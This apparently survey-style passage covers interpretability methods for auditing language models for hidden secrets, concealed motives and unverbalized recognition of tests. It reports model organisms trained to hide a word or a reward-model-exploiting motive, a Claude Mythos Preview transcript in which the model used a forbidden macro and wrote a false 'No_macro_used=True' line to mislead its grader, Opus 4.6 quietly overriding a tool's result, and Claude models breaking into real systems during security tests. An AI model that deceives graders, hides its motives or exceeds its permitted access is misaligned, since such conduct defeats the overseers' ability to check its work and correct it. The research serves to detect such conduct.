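Flow-NLA's explanations were about as useful to the judge as the others and had fewer writing defects, but most of their claims were still unsupported. The new objective may not be the only cause of the improvement. Flow-NLA also scores explanations with a running average of the reconstructor's weights, which the standard recipe doesn't do. And for Qwen, the released and retrained NLAs share an objective, yet the gap between them is nearly as large as the gap between the retrained NLA and Flow-NLA.

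### Support in the text is not truth about the model

All of these rates come from comparing explanations with the input text, but an explanation is supposed to describe the model's state. If a model has learned to hint at the word "moon" without writing it, an explanation that mentions the moon may be right about the model, but a judge who sees only the text would call it unsupported. Conversely, a claim that matches the text may describe something that the activation no longer contains or that later layers don't use.

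Lek and colleagues' judge skips claims about hidden computation and predictions of future text, because the source text isn't enough to check them. People often want an NLA for these kinds of claims. Nobody knows whether such claims are false as often as claims about the text.

A good reconstruction is not enough to show that an explanation is correct, because a sentence can identify an activation without correctly saying what the activation does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* takes its standard of evidence from an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. The model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and a feature for Texas is active while it works out the answer. When researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature had not represented the state, the answer would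 probably not have changed in this way.

### Which claims does the reconstruction depend on?

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, audited individual claims in the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The audit changes one claim in an explanation to a false alternative, leaves the rest alone, and measures how much worse the reconstruction gets:

grounding of a claim = r(original explanation) − r(explanation with the claim changed)

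The reconstruction score r is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The explanations averaged 0.84. If changing a name lowers r from 0.84 to 0.83, the reconstruction barely depends on that name.

When Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1% of the changes lowered the reconstruction score by more than 0.05. This is a lower bound, because the score isn't very sensitive. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, a related method detected it only 28% of the time. If the audit misses as much, the real figure would be about 7.5%, which is still low.

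Paraphrasing the explanations hardly affected reconstruction, but masking their content words ruined it, so the score depends mostly on the gist. Linear probes recovered specific facts about three times less accurately than the gist, so many of the details probably aren't in the activation. The verbalizer may confabulate because the warm start trains it to write summaries full of names and quotations, and it keeps adding them when the activation doesn't contain any.

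When the verbalizer was rewarded directly for grounded claims, its reward went up, but the separate audit found no improvement. The verbalizer had mostly merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed what the reward counted as a claim.

Dingeto also found private codes, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not found in their rewriting tests. Dingeto's experiments used small models and texts made by filling the blanks in a template, so the true content of each activation was known exactly. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor settled on some false wording that the reconstruction depended on. One code used a blank whose value the model hadn't reached yet. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer, the share of these false claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims still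 affected it. The experiments show that standard training can produce such codes, though they may be more likely in a toy setting with few words to choose from.

Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, trains the target model itself. It adds small linear classifiers that have to predict chosen content from the activations, and trains the model to keep that content readable while it learns to predict text:

total loss = language-modeling loss + w · classifier loss

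In the toy setting, new verbalizers then stated the chosen content correctly almost every time. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, they did so 44% to 46% of the time, compared with almost never for an ordinary model.

A separate probe can check the explanations, which may be the more useful result. Dingeto edited explanations to contain lies while keeping the reconstruction score high, which avoided about 87% of the drop in score that lies usually cause. The probe still detected the lies with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 without RECAP. However, RECAP requires choosing in advance which content to keep readable and retraining the target model.

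### Vague answers and leading questions

Activation Oracles have more trouble with vagueness. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle about Qwen3-32B's reasoning on 33 problems in mathematics, logic and physics. Claude Opus classified 49.4% of the 77 answers as vague or generic, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Other answers were specific but wrong. For a problem about arranging plates around a table, for example, the oracle started to discuss the letters in "BANANA".

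The training data may encourage generic answers, because they are less likely to be wrong when a training question asks for details that the activations don't contain. Bauer and colleagues replaced such questions in their own training recipe. They also found that hallucinations generally decreased as the oracle received more activations.

The wording of a question can also influence an oracle's answer. To find out why a model had deliberately underperformed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked either "Why did the assistant answer with this?" or "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question supplies an explanation that the oracle only has to accept. Rewordings like this produced the 10-point shifts in their oracles' scores. Oracles can also confidently invent details when the question is open. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one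 oracle claimed that users choose "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable.

### How much confidence does an answer deserve?

An oracle would be more useful if its wrong answers came with low confidence. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech compared five ways to measure an oracle's confidence in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*. They used four oracles, with 8 to 27 billion weights, and target models that each hint at one of 20 secret words without writing it. The oracle had to name the word, so every answer was clearly right or wrong.

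The table shows the range across the four oracles, with 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. AUC here measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If answers with 80% confidence are right 60% of the time, the gap is 0.2.

| Measure of confidence | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |
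| Probability of the label "very high" among five confidence labels | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
| Probability of the answer word | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Probability of the word compared with the other 19 candidates | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |

An oracle's stated confidence is not a useful guide to whether its answer is right. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher confidence, on average, to its wrong answers. In one pair of examples, an oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, although the agreement among its samples was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

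Comparing the 20 candidates works best and also improves the answers. Accuracy was 22% to 43% when the oracle wrote freely and 53% to 65% when it had to choose from the list. Most of the wrong free answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password", often taken from the question. On the same samples, the list method found the right word between a third and half of the time, so the oracle had apparently extracted more than it wrote. But the method requires a list that contains the right answer, which someone looking for an unknown hidden goal doesn't have.

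On a similar task, Bauer and colleagues used repeated sampling, which needs no list. They asked the oracle each question ten times and kept an answer only if at least 80% of the samples agreed. A single answer was right 46.6% of the time. The filter kept answers for 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those answers were right.

For 1,000 questions, this means:

- Without the filter, you get about 466 right answers and 534 wrong ones.
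- With the filter, you get 194 answers, of which about 183 are right and 11 are wrong.
- For the other 806 questions, you get no answer, although a single attempt would have been right on roughly 283 of them.

This tradeoff makes sense only if a false alarm is worse than a missed secret. A lower agreement threshold keeps more answers but lets through more mistakes. Agreement also measures only whether answers are consistent, not whether they are correct. In Jakkli and colleagues' arithmetic test, the oracle kept answering 10 or 12 whatever the problem was, and a filter might well have kept those answers. Longer answers are harder to filter because two samples can express the same idea in different words.

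### What the explanations leave out

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to twelve models that conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The word appeared in the explanations at only 14% to 27% of tokens. Some of the other explanations may not have omitted it, because the activation at a given token need not contain the word. Still, someone who reads only a few explanations may never see it. At a rate of 14%, the explanations at five independently chosen tokens would all lack the word 47% of the time.

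Dingeto's experiments with templates provide clearer evidence, because probes could show what information the activations contained. For some of the blanks, a probe read the right value from the activation 55% to 72% of the time, but the verbalizer stated it only 15% to 26% of the time.

An oracle can learn not to report something, as with the oracles for models fixated on Italian food or submarines. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to conceal one of five words, then trained an oracle on the activations of each copy. The effect was clearest for models that had trained only on the guessing game and were willing to give hints. For these models, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the exact word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a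 model with the same secret. The differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse requests for the word.

The information did reach these oracles. A linear probe on an oracle's own activations, at layer 33 of 36, identified the concealed word far more often than chance, but the unembedding ranked the word low. Bersia and Gaintseva found that removing the oracle's adapter from layers 18 to 23 restored more of the word's probability than removing it from other layers. Training had therefore changed how the oracle turned the information into an answer.

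The blind spot is in the oracle, not in the model it reads. On models that concealed both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle whose training included "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. The oracles often gave a wrong word a high probability, so looking for low confidence wouldn't reliably reveal the problem. These results cover only one base model and five words, but they are a good reason to use an oracle whose training didn't involve the suspected trait.

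Some information may also be impossible for a model to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behavior set off by a particular trigger. The model may be unable to name the trigger even though other interpretability methods can detect it in the activations. They call this concern speculative, and it didn't seem to limit their own audits. It is hard to test because a verbalizer that fails to mention something may just lack the right training. The "leaf" oracle could report "moon", so its failure to report "leaf" clearly didn't mean that such words are impossible to report.

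## Can these methods find what a model hides or leaves unsaid?

To test whether a method can find hidden information, researchers need to know what is hidden. They can't know this for an ordinary model, so they build model organisms, which are models trained to have a particular hidden trait. For example, if they trained a model to hide the word "moon", they know that an oracle that answers "tide" is wrong.

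Success on a model organism doesn't show that a method would work on an ordinary model. A model organism's hidden trait usually comes from a short round of fine-tuning on one subject, while the training of a commercial model changes many behaviors at once. Nobody knows whether a motive that developed unintentionally during such training would leave similar traces. Failure is somewhat more informative, because a method that misses a simple implanted secret probably won't find a subtler one.

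### Three kinds of secret

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that Cywiński and coauthors had built in 2025 to keep three kinds of secret:

- **A word.** Each of 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B gives hints about a word such as "gold" but never writes it.
- **A belief about the user.** Other versions of Gemma 2 9B answer questions as though the user had a particular gender, and deny knowing it when someone asks.
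- **An instruction.** Llama 3.3 70B receives an instruction in base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. It follows the instruction without revealing it.

The target models gave harmless replies to prompts meant to make them reveal the secret. The oracle received one direct question along with the activations for the whole prompt. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of each question and kept the one that worked better on separate validation prompts.

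The oracle was right about the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method (one that uses the model's internals). It scored 59% on the hidden instruction, compared with 52% for the best white-box method, and also did better on the user's gender. The oracle was much easier to use, because the earlier methods needed up to four steps that their developers had tuned by hand for each secret.

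In the best black-box method, which uses no internals, the researcher starts a user message with a phrase such as "The secret is" and has the model finish it. The models had learned to keep the secret when writing as the assistant, but this method has them write as the user. The oracle beat it on only two of the three tests.

The hidden instruction appears in the prompt in base64, so recovering it is weaker evidence that the oracle reads more than the text than recovering the secret word, which the prompt doesn't contain. Base64 is a standard encoding that anyone who sees the whole prompt can decode, although Karvonen and colleagues write that none of the secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone.

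### Subtracting the original model

Someone who audits a fine-tuned model often has the original model as well. They can run both on the same text and subtract the activations:

δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

Subtracting one model's activations from another's on the same text is a form of model diffing. Most of what the two models compute about the text cancels, and what remains comes from the fine-tuning. Activation Addition also subtracts activations, but it uses two texts and one model.

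Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed a method called the Activation Difference Lens:

1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. Take the differences at a middle layer and average them separately for each of the first five tokens. This gives five vectors.
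3. Read each vector with a Patchscope and with the logit lens.
4. Add each vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated requests, using the largest coefficient that leaves the text coherent.

One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. The Patchscope's top tokens for this model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee". For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks" and "investments".

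To test the method, Minder and colleagues gave the readings to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. They used 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion weights. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, the agent did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The second ratio is probably so large because the chat-only agents found almost no details.

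### Why narrow fine-tuning makes the task easier

A model's activations on the first few tokens of an unrelated web page can reveal what it was fine-tuned on. Minder and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can predict the examples better by shifting its activations toward baking, whatever the text is about. When they removed this constant shift, the fine-tuned model got worse at predicting its training data and better at predicting unrelated text.

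Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the shift, though in some cases the model then learned the intended trait less well. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training, such as ordinary chat models. A method could score well on narrowly trained models just by finding the constant shift.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore used secret-word and gender models whose fine-tuning data was 90% ordinary chat. They also trained six models on an even mix of ordinary chat and harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. Training on such advice can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. They gave the activation differences to an oracle and asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An agent then used the answers to guess what the fine-tuning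 had done.

The oracle and the Activation Difference Lens both averaged 2 out of 5, slightly more than black-box methods. A score of 2 means that the agent identified the subject, such as risky finance. Higher scores require noticing that something is wrong with the model, but only one of the six models showed emergent misalignment, so higher scores may not have been possible for the others. The oracle was more practical because it needed no tuning for the task, whereas the researchers had to generate about 100 responses to find a good steering strength for the Activation Difference Lens.

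### Describing the difference in words

NLAs learn to describe whole activations, so a difference between two activations is unfamiliar input. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* first tested whether NLAs could handle such vectors, using word analogies. If you take the activation for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the description should mention "queen". Across NLAs for four models, the descriptions contained the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never contained the subtracted word. The rate was still 77% to 82% after excluding cases in which the added word ("woman") could evoke the answer by itself.

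The NLAs then described the differences between secret-word models and their originals, using prompts that never mention the secret. They named the right word for most of the models, and did best at tokens before the user's message, such as those that mark the start of a turn. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so the activations at these tokens are the same whatever the user asks. An auditor could therefore find the word without writing a clever prompt or letting the fine-tuned model write anything.

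A control showed that some of these successes mean little. The researchers checked each description for the other models' secret words and found that "book" and, less often, "song" appeared even for models with quite different secrets. Most of the other words appeared much more often for the model that was hiding them.

Further training on differences, with a reward for naming the secret word, also helped. On models whose secret words were not in the training data, the share of descriptions that named the secret rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B.

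In the audit for harmful advice, the NLA did worse than the other activation-based methods. The table shows average scores on a scale of 1 to 5 for three versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The black-box agent could send up to five prompts to the models, while the other agents had only the readings.

| Fine-tuned on | Activation Difference Lens | Activation Oracle | NLA | Black-box agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
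| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The NLA's descriptions tended to open with a genre label, such as "Blog-style article tone", and to mention the subject only in passing. The agent took the genre to be the main finding. Three models are too few to rank the other two methods, especially as the oracle scored higher on financial advice and lower on the other two subjects. The scores are higher than the 2 out of 5 in Karvonen and colleagues' test, probably in part because these models were fine-tuned without ordinary chat mixed in and show much stronger misalignment.

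### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a harder audit, in which many odd behaviors share one hidden cause. Marks and coauthors had trained the target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit errors in reward models, which score responses during reinforcement learning. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, but others are dangerous, such as penalizing advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

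The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits, such as putting chocolate in everything, exploited errors in reward models. Identifying the habits alone was not enough. The agent could talk to the model and, depending on the run, also use an NLA, an SAE, a search tool for the training data, or some combination of these.

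In earlier experiments by Bricken and coauthors, SAEs helped agents win only if the SAE's training data included the invented documents. Such an SAE may mainly be a complicated way to search the training data, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLA and SAE on general text only.

Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and found explanations describing this as a known reward-model bias. These explanations appeared most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn.

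The NLA raised the success rate when the agent could search all the training data. When the agent could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, the NLA added nothing. The agent often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. Agents with less data to search did better, because those with all of it assumed the problem came from the later stages of training and mostly looked there. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviors the agents found. It mainly helped them connect a behavior they had already noticed to its cause.

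A success rate of 12% to 15% still means that about six out of seven audits fail. The audit also had two advantages that an audit of an unfamiliar model might lack:

- Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA at a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA trained two thirds of the way through named individual preferences but not reward models. Someone auditing a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose.
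- The NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights contained knowledge of the Oxford study. Some explanations even named the study. This knowledge may have come partly from the verbalizer instead of the activation. Running the same NLA on activations from the original Haiku 3.5 would help to separate the two.

The second point matters less if the auditor only wants to find the secret, since a leak from the verbalizer reveals it too. It is also rather encouraging, because oracles trained on a model that already has a trait have sometimes become unable to detect that trait.

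### Measuring whether a model recognizes a test

Safety tests are less informative if the model recognizes them and behaves better than it otherwise would. Developers usually measure this evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute figures that show why this count can mislead. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

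Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for cases where Opus 4.6 recognizes a test without saying so. They picked 50 random tokens from each response and generated an explanation for each token. They counted a transcript as aware if a grader model judged that at least one explanation referred to a test. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

Nobody can check directly whether the model recognized a test, so they changed the conditions in three ways that should make recognition more or less likely:

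1. **Tests and real use.** They compared 16 evaluations with real conversations. The measure exceeded 5% on ten of the evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic gives figures of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1% for ordinary use of Claude. In real coding sessions, the NLA flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, and both were about designing evaluations.
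2. **Steering.** They computed a vector from a prompt stating that the model was undergoing a test and a matched prompt without this statement. Adding the vector increased the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced the measure.
3. **More realistic prompts.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts for eleven evaluations. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help to identify it. The measure fell or stayed the same every time, though several of the differences were within the margin of error.

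All three results go in the expected direction, but text inversion could explain two of them. A verbalizer that recovers part of a benchmark question might recognize the benchmark itself, whether or not the target model did, and it would do so less often if the question were rewritten. The steering result is better evidence that the explanations depend on the activations. However, the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may have described the added vector. The steering result therefore doesn't show how well the NLA detects recognition that arises without steering.

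### Why the measure isn't a probability

The measure failed on the blackmail test, where Opus 4.6 wrote about its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long, but even the explanations right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the measure as relative. If one evaluation scores 26% and another 5%, the model probably recognizes the first more often. But a score of 26% doesn't mean that the model recognized 26% of the problems, or that it was 26% confident. The number also depends on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. If one explanation in 200 referred to a test by mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in 50 would be

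1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

The low rates on real conversations suggest that such mistakes are rare there, but they could be more common on text that looks like an exam.

You could also ask the model afterward whether it had been in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because a model that rereads the whole conversation may notice clues it missed the first time, and because it may not answer honestly. They speculate that an NLA will make fewer new inferences because it receives only one activation at a time.

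### A model that marks the tests it recognizes

Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism whose answers show whether it recognized the prompt as a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model to keep using the symbol in its answers without mentioning the symbol or the evaluation in its written reasoning.

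How often the model adds the symbol depends on what it is told about its situation. With a system prompt that identified it as a member of the invented family, the model added the symbol to 5.0% of its answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The rate rose to 94.3% when the prompt also said that this was an evaluation, and fell to zero when the prompt said that it was not. When the system prompt gave no such information, the model mainly responded to the format of exam questions. It added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, but to only 14.8% on WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

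The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model wrote it. They tested ten linear probes, 22 readouts from the Jacobian lens and an Activation Oracle. These are the AUCs for the best version of each, just before the model starts to reason:

| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
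| BBH, reasoning problems | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

None of the methods worked reliably on all four sets, even though Donnelly and colleagues report the version of each with the best median. The BBH results are also less impressive than they look, because the first word of the prompt alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. Most of the oracle's score may not come from its training, since an untrained copy of Qwen reached a median of 0.580 when the researchers also chose its best readout.

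These results are compatible with those for Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared averages over many transcripts, while Donnelly and colleagues needed the right answer for each prompt, which is much harder. If Opus 4.6 recognized every SWE-bench problem as a test, a method that detected this in 26% of them would be enough to distinguish the benchmark from ordinary use, but it would miss the other 74%.

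Donnelly and colleagues didn't test an NLA, so an NLA might do better. Their model also responds to a different kind of test. Its symbol tends to appear on prompts where the original Qwen remarks that a question looks like an exam, but not on those where Qwen suspects that someone is testing its behavior, which is the kind of suspicion the blackmail test depends on.

### Two cases from the development of Claude

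Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA's explanations described the user as a native Russian speaker long before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They also counted how often the explanations mentioned each language in five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. The language of the coming reply appeared early and persistently, while other foreign languages hardly appeared.

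This made them suspect that someone had translated the training prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such data would learn to look for signs of the user's "real" language. They searched the data and found such examples. This evidence is independent of the NLA and supports the explanation well, but showing that the examples caused the behavior would require retraining the model without them.

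In the second case, Opus 4.6 ignored a tool's result. The user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the NLA's explanations, the model had already worked out 491 before it called the tool. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers think it noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

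They checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem. When the model wrote its answer, it drew on its own result and the tool's, but more on its own. The graph therefore confirms that the model calculated the answer early. It doesn't test the claim about deception, which still depends on the explanations and where they appeared.

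### How laboratories use these tools now

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In one transcript from the training of Mythos Preview, the task instructions prohibited macros, but the model used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The NLA's explanations described this line as a way to mislead the grader. The script shows the macro and the false line, but the model's written output doesn't discuss a grader, so the explanations add suggestive evidence about its motive.

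Anthropic's researchers use NLAs to form hypotheses and then try to confirm them in other ways. In May 2026, Anthropic considered the method too expensive for large-scale monitoring of a model in training.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and toward problems that directly affect safety.

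Audits before release can still miss serious problems. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic acknowledged that its audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behavior, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. These audits use many methods besides reading activations, so the failure is weak evidence about NLAs in particular.

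In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is that investigations of misbehavior often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey doesn't consider these tools reliable enough yet to be a primary line of defense.
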